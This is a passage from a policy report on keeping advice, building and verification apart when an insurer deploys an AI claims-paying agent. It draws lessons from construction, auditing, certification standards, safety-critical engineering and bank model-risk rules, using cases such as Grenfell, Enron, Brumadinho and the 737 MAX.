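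Integration also saves time, because construction can start before the design is finished. Konchar and Sanvido studied 351 building projects in *Comparison of U.S. Project Delivery Systems* (1998). After adjusting for differences between them, they estimated that design-build was about 33% faster than design-bid-build from the start of design to completion, and about 6% cheaper per unit of floor area.

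A single firm is also easier to hold liable. In *United States v. Spearin* (1918), the Supreme Court held that a contractor who follows the owner's plans is not responsible for defects in them. An owner who hires the architect and contractor separately may therefore have to prove which of them caused a fault, whereas a design-build firm can't blame a designer that the owner hired.

In line with part of this argument, the FAR exempts firms that do development work from the bans on supplying what they specified, because these firms can often start production earlier and with more knowledge. The Department of Energy text calls their competitive advantage unavoidable and "not considered unfair". The exemption would be large if applied to AI, because building a custom agent is mostly development work. A firm that designed the insurer's agent from scratch could probably both specify and build the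 controls.

But an insurer can get much of the benefit without giving the builder control of the standard. The adviser could show a draft to several software firms, ask which requirements are impractical and make the final decision on the requirements itself. The FAR similarly allows industry representatives to help prepare specifications under government supervision.

The evidence on quality is also weaker than the evidence on speed. Konchar and Sanvido relied on project participants to rate the finished buildings, and participants could not rate defects they could not see. A survey like this of Edinburgh's schools in 2006 would have missed the problem with the wall ties. Liability also depends on detection, because an owner can sue only after somebody finds the fault. Integrated design and build is a reasonable choice when an outsider holds the original requirements and can inspect the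 work before the builder covers it up. Otherwise, the owner is relying on the builder to report its own departures from the requirements.

### Grenfell Tower and the assumption that someone else is checking

Projects with separate roles can fail too. On June 14, 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people after it spread through combustible cladding added during a refurbishment. The refurbishment involved an architect, a fire engineer, a main contractor, a cladding subcontractor and the council's building control department. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) found that everyone involved in choosing the materials for the outer wall thought someone else was responsible for the materials' safety.

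The fire engineer, Exova, wrote in a draft strategy that the refurbishment would not make fire spread more easily over the outside of the building. It said a later version would confirm this but never produced one, and the tower's management organisation did not make sure that it did. The main contractor, Rydon, then took over the project without formally appointing a fire engineer. Harley, the cladding subcontractor, gave fire safety little thought because it expected others, and ultimately building control, to ensure that the design was safe. Building control did not properly examine the design or the materials.

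The architect, Studio E, first worked for the management organisation and then transferred to Rydon under a design-build contract. The project therefore had a single responsible contractor, as supporters of integration recommend, and several specialists who might have objected. Neither feature protected the residents, because nobody had established who would check the wall as a whole.

Adding checkers can make a system less safe if they become less careful because they rely on one another. Suppose one careful checker catches 70% of faults. Three such checkers whose misses are unrelated would catch about 97%. But if each relies on the others and catches only 20%, the three together catch about 49%, which is less than the 70% caught by one checker who knows that nobody else will look.

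### The dutyholder roles

Parliament had already acted on some of these problems before the inquiry finished. The Building Safety Act 2022, together with regulations that took effect in England in October 2023, gives legal duties to named dutyholders:

- The **client**, for whom the project is carried out, must arrange for people to plan, manage and monitor the work so that it complies with building regulations. If there is more than one contractor, the client must appoint a principal designer and a principal contractor in writing.
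- The **principal designer** coordinates the design work and must take all reasonable steps to ensure that a building constructed to that design would comply.
- The **principal contractor** has the matching duty for the construction work.
- Other **designers** and **contractors** remain responsible for their own work and must be competent to do it.

Higher-risk buildings also have to pass fixed checkpoints. A residential building counts as higher-risk if it has two or more homes and is at least 18 metres or seven storeys tall. The client needs approval from the Building Safety Regulator before construction starts and again before residents move in. At completion, the client, principal designer and principal contractor each sign a statement about compliance. During construction, the client must get approval before any major change to the approved plans and must notify the regulator of certain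 smaller changes. This makes it harder for a builder to swap a material and redraw the plans afterwards.

The law allows one firm to hold more than one role, so a competent design-build company can be both principal designer and principal contractor. The protection comes from assigning each duty to a named party and from having an outside regulator hold the approved plans. This arrangement can cause delays. In 2025, the regulator often took far longer than the intended 12 weeks to approve new high-rise buildings.

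For the claims agent, a similar system would name one person each at the insurer, the adviser and the software firm to answer for each control. Before replacing the approval step, the software firm would have to ask the insurer, and the insurer would have to consult the adviser.

### AI firms with more than one role

Some consultancies that advise on AI controls also sell AI products. IBM's consulting arm advises companies on governing AI, and IBM sells watsonx.governance, software that monitors models and documents their compliance. PwC also advises clients on AI. In May 2024 it announced that it would be the first reseller of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for businesses, and in 2025 it launched a service called Assurance for AI. This doesn't show that either firm has written a biased specification, but if the insurer hired IBM to specify its controls, it would need to ask whether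 another company's monitoring software could meet them.

Developers have also bought stakes in the firms that test AI. Scale AI supplies training data to developers and publishes rankings of their models. In February 2025 it announced that the US AI Safety Institute had chosen it as the first outside evaluator approved to assess models on the institute's behalf. Four months later Meta, which develops its own models, paid about $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale and hired its chief executive. The lack of voting rights limits Meta's formal control, but when Scale ranks models, it may still have to publish a poor result for a company that owns nearly half of it.

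Customers reacted to the deal within days. Reuters reported that Google planned to end its work with Scale, and OpenAI said it was winding down its own. Developers had worried that a supplier tied to Meta could reveal their research plans, a problem procurement lawyers call unequal access to information. Ramo-Wooldridge's competitors had raised a similar objection in the 1950s.

In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would buy Promptfoo, whose software tests AI applications for security weaknesses. A builder can reasonably use such tools to find faults in its own products. A conflict of interest arises if a customer adopts the tool's default tests as its design standard, because the company selling the model then also influences what counts as a failure.

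US procurement rules don't bind a private insurer, but it could write similar terms into its contracts. It could bar the adviser and its affiliates from supplying the agent or its controls until the first contract ends, and require them to disclose any commission from a software supplier. If the adviser's own product is the only one that meets a requirement, the insurer could ask a second adviser whether the requirement is necessary.

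## Separating advice from verification

Suppose the software firm has finished the claims agent and the insurer asks its adviser to certify it. The board will take a certificate to mean that the agent is safe to launch, and the adviser is badly placed to judge that. The board may still like the idea, because the adviser knows the four controls better than anyone, owns no part of the software firm and could start right away.

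### Why the adviser shouldn't certify its own design

The argument has five steps:

1. A certificate that the agent is ready to launch makes two claims: the agent has the four controls (conformance), and those controls are enough (adequacy).
2. The adviser did not build the agent, so it can report a broken requirement without criticising its own work.
3. The adviser chose the controls, so it cannot call them inadequate without criticising its own work.
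4. People are worse at finding mistakes in their own judgement than in other people's.
5. The adviser's certificate is therefore good evidence of conformance but weak evidence of adequacy.

Step 2 holds for clear requirements. If the agent pays out $7,000 without approval, the adviser has no reason to hide it. The fourth control is a harder case because it is vague. Suppose a trained supervisor stops the agent in nine seconds, but the night clerk needs forty. The adviser has to decide whether "staff" in its own sentence meant the supervisor or the clerk, and passing the system lets it avoid admitting that the sentence was unclear.

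Steps 3 and 4 explain how the adviser could miss the fraud ring's $4,900 claims. If the adviser checks the $5,000 threshold against the same fraud records it used the first time, it will probably reach the same answer. A newcomer might ask how much the agent could pay into one bank account in a day.

Step 4 is the easiest to dispute, because authors often improve their own drafts and the adviser knows which of its assumptions were guesses. The adviser should look again once testing has produced new facts. But it has already missed the remaining gaps once, so a competent outsider is likely to find more of them.

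The adviser could instead certify only that the system conforms to the standard, on a certificate that also names whoever judged whether the standard is adequate. If nobody did, that line would be blank, and the board would see that the judgment was missing.

### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Enron, an energy company, collapsed in December 2001. In 2000, it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, including consulting and tax. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing in the 1990s.

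The most damaging overlap involved partnerships that Enron used to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. The Powers report, written by a committee of Enron's board in 2002, says that Andersen billed $5.7 million for advice on two sets of these deals, on top of its audit fees. Andersen then audited accounts that depended on the deals. In November 2001, Enron cut its reported profits for 1997 to 2000 by about $586 million.

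Andersen also had a financial reason to keep Enron happy. In February 2001, its partners discussed whether to drop Enron, noted that fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep the client. The next month, after Enron complained, Andersen removed from Enron matters a partner who had objected to the company's accounting. The Supreme Court overturned Andersen's criminal conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

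People often cite Enron as proof that auditors should not consult for the companies they audit. A ban would have stopped Andersen from advising Enron on the partnerships and then reviewing its own advice as auditor. It would have done less to reduce the financial pressure on Andersen to keep Enron as a client, because Andersen would still have risked losing $25 million in audit fees.

### The Brumadinho dam

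On January 25, 2019, a dam holding waste from Vale's iron ore mine near Brumadinho, Brazil, collapsed and killed 270 people. In September 2018, a Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had declared the dam stable.

TÜV SÜD was also advising Vale on the risks of its dams. The firm's engineers had calculated a safety factor of 1.09 against liquefaction, in which wet waste suddenly loses its strength and flows. A safety factor is strength divided by load, so a structure at 1.0 is about to fail. Outside experts had recommended a minimum of 1.3 to Vale. In a May 2018 email that Brazilian investigators obtained, a TÜV SÜD engineer doubted that the dam would pass and expected Vale to press the firm to sign anyway. TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility for the collapse.

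If the email means what it appears to mean, reviewing their own work did not stop the engineers from noticing the problem. They more likely signed because they were under pressure to, and the consulting work gave TÜV SÜD more to lose by refusing.

The legal cases are still open. About 1,500 people are claiming around €600 million from TÜV SÜD in a Munich court, according to *Brumadinho-Dammbruch*, a press release from ECCHR, a human rights group that filed a criminal complaint over the collapse. The court scheduled hearings for December 2, 3 and 10, 2026, and Munich prosecutors had still not charged anyone. Engineers who certified the dam were due to give evidence, according to *Engenheiros que atestaram estabilidade de barragem da Vale em Brumadinho serão ouvidos* (Nascimento, 2026). One issue is what a TÜV SÜD engineer knew about the dam, according to *Münchner Prozess um Dammbruch mit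 270 Toten geht weiter* (Abendzeitung, 2026).

Costa (2026), in *Brumadinho*, reports that a panel of Brazil's Superior Court of Justice reopened the criminal case against Vale's former president in June 2026. On June 16, the panel was due to start hearing appeals from three TÜV SÜD engineers and one Vale engineer seeking to end the prosecution.

### Rules against checking what you advised on

Accounting, certification, inspection and internet regulation each have rules on combining advice with checking. The table leaves out minor exceptions.

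| Rule | What the checker may not do | Gap between advice and checking | Rotation | If there is a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, section 201, and the SEC's rule | Keep the client's books, design its financial systems, value its assets or run its internal audit, among other services | The ban covers the period under audit and the whole engagement | Lead and reviewing partners change after five years | Another firm does the audit |
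| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Sell management-system consultancy to anyone, or internal audits to certified clients | Two years | None | The client waits or uses another certifier |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Also advise its AI certification clients on information security, data protection or risk management | Two years, as in 17021-1 | None | As in 17021-1 |
| ISO/IEC 17020:2026, Type A | Design, supply, own, use or maintain the item inspected or a competing one | No fixed period | None | It cannot inspect as Type A |
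| ISO/IEC 17020:2026, Type non-A | Have one person both design and inspect the same item | No fixed period | None | A colleague inspects |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Sell the platform other services related to the matters audited | 12 months before the audit and 12 months after | The audit firm changes after ten consecutive years | The platform chooses another auditor |

**Financial audits.** The SEC, which regulates US securities markets, tightened its rules before Enron failed, in *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*. Section 201 of the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* then banned a list of services outright, and the SEC's *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence* (2003) put the Act's independence provisions into effect. Services not on the list fall under the SEC's general standard in the Code of Federal Regulations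 (2021). Under that standard, a service is suspect if it gives the auditor and client a mutual or conflicting interest, makes the auditor check its own work, puts the auditor in the role of management or staff, or makes the auditor the client's advocate.

The Act left tax advice off the list, and auditors may sell it if the client's audit committee approves, according to the Journal of Accountancy. Congress also did not require companies to change audit firms regularly and ordered only a study of the idea.

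ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers bodies that certify management systems, which are the ways companies organise particular types of work. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from an Indian accreditation board, reproduces the standard's clauses. A certifier may not sell management-system consultancy, even to companies it doesn't certify. If a related firm has advised a client, waiting two years before certifying that client is a "recognized mitigation" of the threat to impartiality. The same wait applies to individual auditors who have advised the client. The certifier also may not suggest that certification will be easier or cheaper for companies that hire a particular consultant.

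Advice is harder to separate from verification when certifiers use freelancers. European Accreditation's *Question 33.1 Impartiality* describes certifiers most of whose contracted auditors also work as consultants.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025 (ISO, 2025), adds rules for bodies that certify AI management systems. BSI, Britain's national standards body, said it was meant to protect against a "wild west" of unchecked providers. Certifiers may give public courses using generic information, but not training designed for one client. They may assess whether a client is ready for an audit, but may not carry out an internal audit and call it an "inspection" or "assessment". A certificate of this kind covers how the insurer manages AI, but it would not establish that staff can stop the claims agent in ten seconds.

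ISO/IEC 17020 applies to inspectors of products, installations and processes. The 2012 edition, which BBSQ's *DBNS ISO/IEC 17020:2012* (2022) reproduces, defined three types of inspection body. Type A was independent of everyone involved. Type B was an in-house unit that served only its parent organisation, and its inspectors did not design or maintain the items they inspected. Type C could design and inspect the same item, but normally had to use different people for the two jobs.

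The March 2026 edition has only two types, A and non-A, which ISO (2026) says reduces ambiguity. *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), by the Australian accreditation body NATA, shows that the new edition is stricter for Type A bodies, which now may not design competing items either. Type non-A bodies follow essentially the old Type C rules, so an in-house unit no longer has to stay out of design altogether. Accreditations to the 2012 edition remain valid until March 27, 2029, according to UKAS's *Transition arrangements for ISO/IEC 17020:2026*.

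Under the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Article 37, as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, also bans fees that depend on the result. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), the "non-audit services" that can disqualify an auditor include helping to develop a platform's internal controls and even a one-off test of its content moderation for internal purposes. A firm that has audited the platform's financial statements may still apply. The platform must check that its auditor is independent, although it has an interest in the outcome.

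None of these rules governs an insurer's private project, but the insurer could adopt one. If the adviser finished the specification on March 1, 2026, a rule like Article 37 would let it start verifying in March 2027, and a rule like the one in ISO/IEC 17021-1 would let it start in March 2028. Under the Type non-A rule, an employee of the adviser who hadn't worked on the specification could start immediately.

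A waiting period weakens financial ties, and people may also become less attached to their old advice. But if the agent still has the same four controls in 2028, the adviser will still be judging its own design. When verifying adequacy, it would make more sense to exclude the adviser for as long as its design is in use. Rotation has a similar limit, because a new partner may see the work differently but the firm could still lose the same fees.

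### Does consulting make audits worse?

Research on financial audits supports these bans less strongly than the Enron case might suggest. From early 2001, US companies had to disclose what they paid their auditors for other services, and researchers began comparing those fees with the quality of the accounts.

In *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (2002), Frankel, Johnson and Nelson studied about 3,000 companies. Companies where non-audit services made up a larger share of the auditor's fees were more likely to just meet or beat analysts' forecasts, and they had larger unexplained accounting adjustments. Both can be signs that managers are manipulating profits and the auditor is letting them.

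In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied a decision that auditors make themselves, which is whether to warn that a company might not survive. Among 1,158 companies in financial distress, auditors with higher consulting fees were no less likely to give this warning.

The papers measured different things, so both could be right. An auditor might tolerate a small adjustment to profits but still warn of a likely bankruptcy, because investors could sue if the auditor stayed silent. But when Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) adjusted for each company's performance, most of the link found in the first paper disappeared.

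Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) measured failed audits more directly, by whether a company later had to correct its accounts. They found no consistent link between corrections and fees for designing financial systems or doing internal audits, two of the services that Congress banned because they lead to self-review. Few companies had bought systems design from their auditors, so the study could have missed an effect. Companies that paid their auditors more for tax work had fewer corrections, perhaps because the work taught the auditors something useful.

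Later studies suggest that the harm depends on the circumstances. Causholli, Chambers and Payne (2014) found signs that, before Sarbanes-Oxley, audits were weaker when the client bought more consulting the following year. They found little sign of this after the Act. The hope of future sales may therefore matter more than fees already earned. Beardsley, Imdieke and Omer (2021) found lower audit quality in offices that concentrated more on non-audit services, possibly because the extra work distracted them from auditing.

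All of these studies compare companies that chose how much consulting to buy, so they cannot show what the consulting caused. Studies of the period after 2002 also cannot test the effects of the banned services, because auditors no longer sell them to the public companies they audit.

Palmrose, who sat on a panel on audit effectiveness, criticised the SEC's 2000 rule for treating the size of consulting fees as evidence of lost independence. Her professorship was named after PricewaterhouseCoopers, an accounting firm, but later research mostly supports her on this point. Having sold the client some other service does not by itself show that a verifier is biased. The case against letting an adviser certify its own controls is stronger because the adviser would be judging its own work.

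Advisory work might also make a verifier better informed. Suppose an outside verifier detects 70% of the claims agent's faults and reports 95% of those, so the insurer learns of 66.5%. A verifier that has advised the insurer's claims department detects 80% because it knows the staff and systems. If it also reports 95% of what it detects, the insurer learns of 76%. If it reports only 80% because it wants future work, the insurer learns of 64%. In this example, the insurer learns of more faults from the verifier that has advised it as long as that verifier reports more than about 83% of what it detects.

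This benefit applies to faults in the software firm's work but not to gaps in the specification, because the adviser's knowledge includes the assumptions that caused those gaps. An insurer can also pass on much of the useful knowledge by having the adviser answer the verifier's questions for a day.

### When a finding becomes advice

A verifier that has never worked for the insurer can still end up reviewing its own work. Suppose it samples 400 payments above $5,000 and finds that staff bypassed approval in 12 of them. The software firm asks how to prevent this, and the verifier suggests a fix. Six months later, the verifier returns to test that fix.

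The verifier's report could contain any of these statements:

| Statement | Type |
|---|---|
| Approvals were bypassed in 12 of 400 cases. | Finding |
| All 12 cases occurred between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. | Finding, with more detail |
| Staff bypassed approval because no manager was on duty. | Cause |
| The insurer could strengthen approvals at night. | Opportunity for improvement |
| Give each night supervisor a personal approval code. | Advice |

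Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, an auditor may make the two findings and mention the opportunity for improvement, but should not suggest the cause or the solution. ACCREDIA (2016), the Italian accreditation body, says that consultancy includes writing a client's manuals or procedures and giving specific advice or solutions for the client's management system. An auditor may still explain what a requirement means.

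One test of whether a verifier has given advice is whether it could fail the repaired system without contradicting itself. A verifier that reported only the 12 bypassed approvals can test any repair freely, but one that prescribed the personal codes has a stake in their success. It might confirm that every night supervisor has a code and pass the system, without noticing that the supervisors have taped their codes to a shared monitor.

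Even ISO/IEC 17021-1 does not completely separate advice from verification. The client has to analyse the cause of a nonconformity and propose a correction, but the certifier decides whether the proposal is acceptable and later checks whether it worked. A certifier that has accepted a plan may be reluctant to conclude that the plan was poor, although it has less at stake than if it had designed the plan itself.

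The Digital Services Act, by contrast, requires an auditor that doesn't give a fully positive opinion to include "operational recommendations on specific measures to achieve compliance", with a timetable. The platform then has one month to adopt a report on how it will carry them out, or to justify doing something else. The same firm may audit the platform the following year and judge the measures it recommended, a problem that some AI laws also create.

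Auditors have reasonable grounds for making recommendations. A platform that receives only a list of failures may waste months on the wrong repair, and a specific recommendation makes it harder for the platform to claim that nothing could be done. The platform may also choose another solution. But if it follows the recommendation exactly, it will expect a positive opinion next time, and the auditor will find it awkward to refuse.

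### Keeping the verifier out of the repair

In the simplest arrangement, the verifier reports the 12 cases and the adviser designs the repair. The verifier then tests the new approval step against the original requirement that a person approves every payment above $5,000. This uses the adviser's knowledge without giving the verifier a solution of its own to defend.

If the verifier is the only party with the expertise to design the repair, the insurer can hire a **second verifier for remedies**. This firm only needs to test the changed control and anything the change could affect. If verifying the whole agent costs $200,000 and testing the night approvals costs $15,000, the second firm adds 7.5% to the cost. It should design its own tests instead of reusing the first verifier's plan.

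A cheaper option is to use another team at the same firm, as the Type non-A rules would allow. This keeps people from judging their own ideas, but the second team may hesitate to embarrass colleagues or lose the firm a client. Using a second team is probably enough for a minor repair, such as correcting the time zone in a log entry, but not for a control that protects large payments.

A separate reviewer should also check whether the four controls are adequate. The insurer could give the controls to a second adviser for two days and ask how someone could steal money from an agent that satisfied all of them. The second adviser should do this before seeing the first adviser's reasons, which could lead it to the same conclusions. It would have a good chance of suggesting theft through many small claims, and the insurer could then add a daily limit before the software firm starts work.

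The verifier may still notice a weakness in the design standard during testing. In platform audits under the Digital Services Act, the auditor can report such a weakness in a comment. The auditor bases its criteria on the benchmarks that the platform uses to monitor its own compliance. If the platform meets a benchmark that the auditor thinks needs comment, the conclusion is "positive with comments", according to the European Commission. The claims agent's verifier could similarly pass the approval control and add a comment about the $4,900 claims. If the verifier expects to verify the agent again, it should leave the choice of a new limit to someone else.

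## How safety and banking standards grade independence

Engineering and banking standards have rules for when a colleague on another team is independent enough to check a system, and most require more independence as the possible harm grows. Proposals for auditing frontier AI similarly use graded levels of assurance.

### Five arrangements in IEEE 1012

IEEE 1012, the engineering association's standard for verification and validation, sets requirements by integrity level, from level 1 for systems whose failure would hardly matter to level 4 for those whose failure could kill people. It divides independence into the same technical, managerial and financial kinds as the Shuttle review: the checkers think for themselves, choose what to check and don't depend on the developer for their budget. With full managerial independence, they also send their findings to the developers and the project's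 managers at the same time, without needing anyone's approval first.

Few projects have all three kinds of independence in full. An annex to the IEEE (2005) edition describes five arrangements, and the table shows them applied to the claims agent.

| Arrangement | Technical | Managerial | Financial | Who checks the claims agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Full | Full | Full | An outside firm that the insurer hires |
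| Modified | Full | Partial | Full | An outside firm that the main contractor selects |
| Integrated | Partial | Full | Full | An outside firm that works alongside the programmers |
| Internal | Partial | Partial | Partial | Staff of the software firm who did not build the agent |
| Embedded | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | The programmers' own teammates |

The integrated arrangement gives programmers quick feedback, but outsiders who sit with them every day may start to share their assumptions. According to the annex, regulations generally require the classical arrangement at level 4, and the modified one is suitable for level 3.

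Financial independence matters most when a project is running late. The National Academies advised NASA to widen its checks, regardless of cost, when an undiscovered error would be expensive, the changes were large and the deadline was close. The same report warned that managers facing deadlines and tight budgets may cut verification instead.

### From an independent person to an independent organisation

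IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that protect people, such as one that shuts off the gas in a chemical plant. It grades each protective function by safety integrity level (SIL). For a function that is needed no more than once a year, SIL 1 means it fails less than one time in 10. The limit is one in 100 at SIL 2, one in 1,000 at SIL 3 and one in 10,000 at SIL 4.

Somebody then has to assess whether the system is safe enough, and the standard sets a minimum distance between that assessor and the people who did the work. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* quotes the rule, which amounts to this:

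| Assessor | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent person | Enough | Sometimes enough | Not enough | Not enough |
| Independent department | More than needed | Safer choice | Sometimes enough | Not enough |
| Independent organisation | More than needed | More than needed | Safer choice | Required |

An independent person had no part in the work and no direct responsibility for it. An independent department is separate from the departments that did the work, and an independent organisation has its own management and resources. Where the table gives two options, the more independent assessor is better if the company has not built anything similar before, the design is complex, or the technology is new.

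Where the standard requires an "independent organisation", a company may be able to use its own safety body if that body is skilled and separately managed, according to IEC answers that Omron reproduces. A company without such people may have to hire outsiders even where the standard requires only an independent person. Intertek (2026) sells assessments to companies that need an outside organisation at SIL 3 and above.

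### The claims agent at two risk levels

Suppose the insurer gives the claims agent two jobs. In the first, the agent pays food-spoilage claims, and a software cap blocks any payment above $500. In the second, the agent handles health-insurance customers' requests for urgent treatment, and a software rule sends every refusal to a doctor before it takes effect. IEC 61508 is about harm to people, so it applies to the first job only by analogy.

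The level depends on how often the control may fail when it is needed:

highest acceptable failure rate = failures the insurer can tolerate per year ÷ times per year the control is needed

Suppose the agent tries to make an excessive payment once a year, and the insurer can tolerate one going through every 20 years. The cap may then fail on one attempt in 20, or 5%, which is within SIL 1. An independent person, such as a programmer at the software firm who never worked on the agent, could assess the cap.

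Suppose the agent tries to refuse urgently needed treatment once a year, and the insurer will tolerate one refusal getting through every 2,000 years. The rule may then fail only once in 2,000 attempts, or 0.05%, which requires SIL 3. SIL 3 calls for at least an independent department, but an independent organisation would be the safer choice because AI agents are new and the insurer has little experience with them.

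The answer is only as reliable as the estimates. If the insurer decided that one wrongful refusal every 500 years was tolerable, the requirement would fall to SIL 2, and a department inside the software firm could do the assessment. Whoever picks the tolerable rate can therefore make the check cheaper and less independent, which is a good reason not to let the builder pick it.

### Which jobs one person may hold on a railway

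European railway standards specify which jobs one person may combine. Under the 2011 edition of EN 50128, which covered signalling software, one person could write the requirements for a component, design it and program it. At the two highest safety levels, a second person had to test the component and a third had to verify the work. At lower levels, the person who verified the software could also validate it.

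All of these people could work for the same company, but at the highest levels the validator could not report to the project manager. The company needed the validator's agreement before releasing the software. A separate assessor had to be independent of the project and normally of the supplier, though the safety authority could accept an in-house assessor.

EN 50716 replaced this standard in 2023. The Norwegian edition (NEK, 2023) still has a clause on "Organization and independence of roles". According to LDRA, which sells software-testing tools, the new standard has more detailed requirements for organisational independence and points out that commercial pressure can compromise safety decisions. It also no longer requires an assessor for software at the lowest level.

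If the insurer followed the stricter railway rules, the programmer who wrote the approval step for large payments could not test it. The person who decided whether the agent was ready could work for the software firm, but could not report to the manager responsible for delivering the agent by spring.

### How US bank regulators loosened the separation

Banks use statistical models to decide whom to lend to and how much capital to hold. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7. It asked for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the incentives, competence and influence to get a model changed.

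Validators were generally staff who had not developed the model, did not use it and had no stake in whether it passed. Excluding users makes sense because a trading desk, for example, may like a model that makes its positions look safe. Developers could do some of the validation, but an independent party had to review that work and add checks of its own. Banks were supposed to review every model at least once a year. Validation here includes judging whether the design is sound, so it covers part of what this report calls adequacy.

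US regulators replaced SR 11-7 on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) still asks for effective challenge by people with "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity", but it no longer describes validators as people who are not involved in developing or using the model. It says the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure", and it leaves the timing of reviews to the bank. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, which they expect to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

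The change has some merit, because a separate validation department can fill in forms without understanding the model, and a small bank may have only two people who do understand it. But an examiner can check an organisation chart in minutes, whereas judging rigour takes expertise and time. Validators' own assessments of their rigour may not help, since the auditors in the experiments by Moore and colleagues would probably have described their work as rigorous.

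Banks already checked riskier models more often before the change. In a 2025 survey by ProSight, 57% of banks that sorted models into three risk tiers fully revalidated the riskiest tier every two years. About half fully revalidated the middle tier every three years, and 37% fully revalidated the lowest tier every five years.

The new guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI, because regulators considered both too new and fast-changing. In a bulletin issued the same day, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC said that regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI. On November 4 it issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners. "Super intelligence" is the term the agency now uses for AI, following an executive order.

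Under the OCC (2026) framework, uses with more serious consequences "may warrant" tighter limits on autonomy and more independent validation. Both depend on the possible harm, not on how advanced the technology is. A simple agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

The framework sets no enforceable requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). If a bank ran a system like the claims agent, an examiner could ask who had validated it and how independent they were. But neither document requires the bank to separate its validators from its developers.

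### Does independent verification pay for itself?

Independence costs money, and few studies have measured what it buys. Two of the best known reached opposite conclusions.

In the early 1980s, NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory tried independent verification on two medium-sized flight dynamics projects. This kind of software runs on the ground and calculates a spacecraft's orbit and orientation. The laboratory compared the projects with two similar earlier ones on measures including productivity, reliability and ease of maintenance. *A practical experience with independent verification and validation* reports that the method neither helped the process nor improved the product. In *Methodology Evaluation*, a workshop presentation on the work, Page described it as covering "one class of application".

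James Arthur and colleagues at Virginia Tech ran a more direct comparison with NASA funding and published it in the magazine *Computer* in 1999. Two groups developed software from the same requirements, but only one had an independent verification team. According to their technical report, *Adding Value to the Software Development Process* (1998), the group with the team found its errors earlier and needed significantly less time, on average, to remove them. Its finished system also did substantially better in a test of whether it worked correctly. Arthur was persuaded that independence matters, and in 2000 he and his colleague Nance wrote *Verification and Validation Without Independence: A Recipe for Failure*.

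Both samples are tiny. Arthur's team analysed many faults but had only one group of each kind. Its statistics can show that one group removed faults faster, but not that the verifiers were the reason, because that group may have had better programmers. The laboratory had two projects of each kind, built at different times, and other changes between them could have hidden a benefit.

The studies also differed somewhat in what they measured. Arthur's team looked at faults and how well the product worked. The laboratory also looked at productivity, so time programmers spent dealing with the verifiers could count against the method. Its developers had built flight dynamics software many times before, which probably left fewer faults for outsiders to find.

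NASA continued to support independent verification and opened a facility for it in West Virginia in 1993. In *A Case Study of IV&V Cost Effectiveness*, Neal, McCaugherty and colleagues (1997) examined its use on software that adjusted the Space Shuttle's steering for the winds on launch day. They used the verifiers' problem reports to assess how well the verifiers caught errors before the coding and testing stages. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show which of those errors the developers would have caught anyway. McCaugherty worked for Intermetrics, a company that did independent verification for the Shuttle.

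NASA reports in a handbook that new tools and perspectives revealed problems in the Shuttle and the space station well into their operation, even though the agency's best engineers had worked on both. This is NASA's account of its own programme and includes no rate, but it is consistent with what Knight and Leveson found about programmers making the same mistakes.

The value of verification depends heavily on what a failure would cost:

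net benefit = (faults found early × saving per fault) + (reduction in the chance of failure × cost of failure) − cost of verification

Suppose verifying the claims agent costs $200,000 and finds 20 faults that would each cost $3,000 more to fix after launch. Fixing them early saves $60,000, so verification must prevent at least $140,000 in expected losses to break even. If the worst failure in food-spoilage claims would cost $100,000, verification can't break even. If a failure in treatment requests would cost $50 million, verification breaks even by reducing the chance of one by 0.28 percentage points. The laboratory's result may therefore be right for ground software that engineers can correct and run again, but unreliable for software that flies with a crew.

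### Separation inside the builder: the Boeing 737 MAX

Several of these standards allow the checker to work for the builder. Such checkers can come under pressure to meet the builder's schedule, as happened at Boeing during the development of the 737 MAX.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of every airliner, so the law lets it delegate much of the work to manufacturers. Boeing has run its own certification unit since 2009. Certification of a new design went roughly as follows:

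1. Boeing submitted plans for showing that the aircraft met each safety rule.
2. The FAA decided which plans to handle itself and which to delegate.
3. Boeing's engineers carried out the tests and analyses.
4. For delegated plans, "authorized representatives", who were Boeing employees acting for the FAA, decided whether the design complied.
5. The FAA certified the aircraft, relying on those decisions.

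About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's unit, and an FAA office of about 45 oversaw them. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 plans for the MAX, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. Under an earlier system, the FAA had appointed such representatives and they had reported to it, but now Boeing selected them and they reported to Boeing managers.

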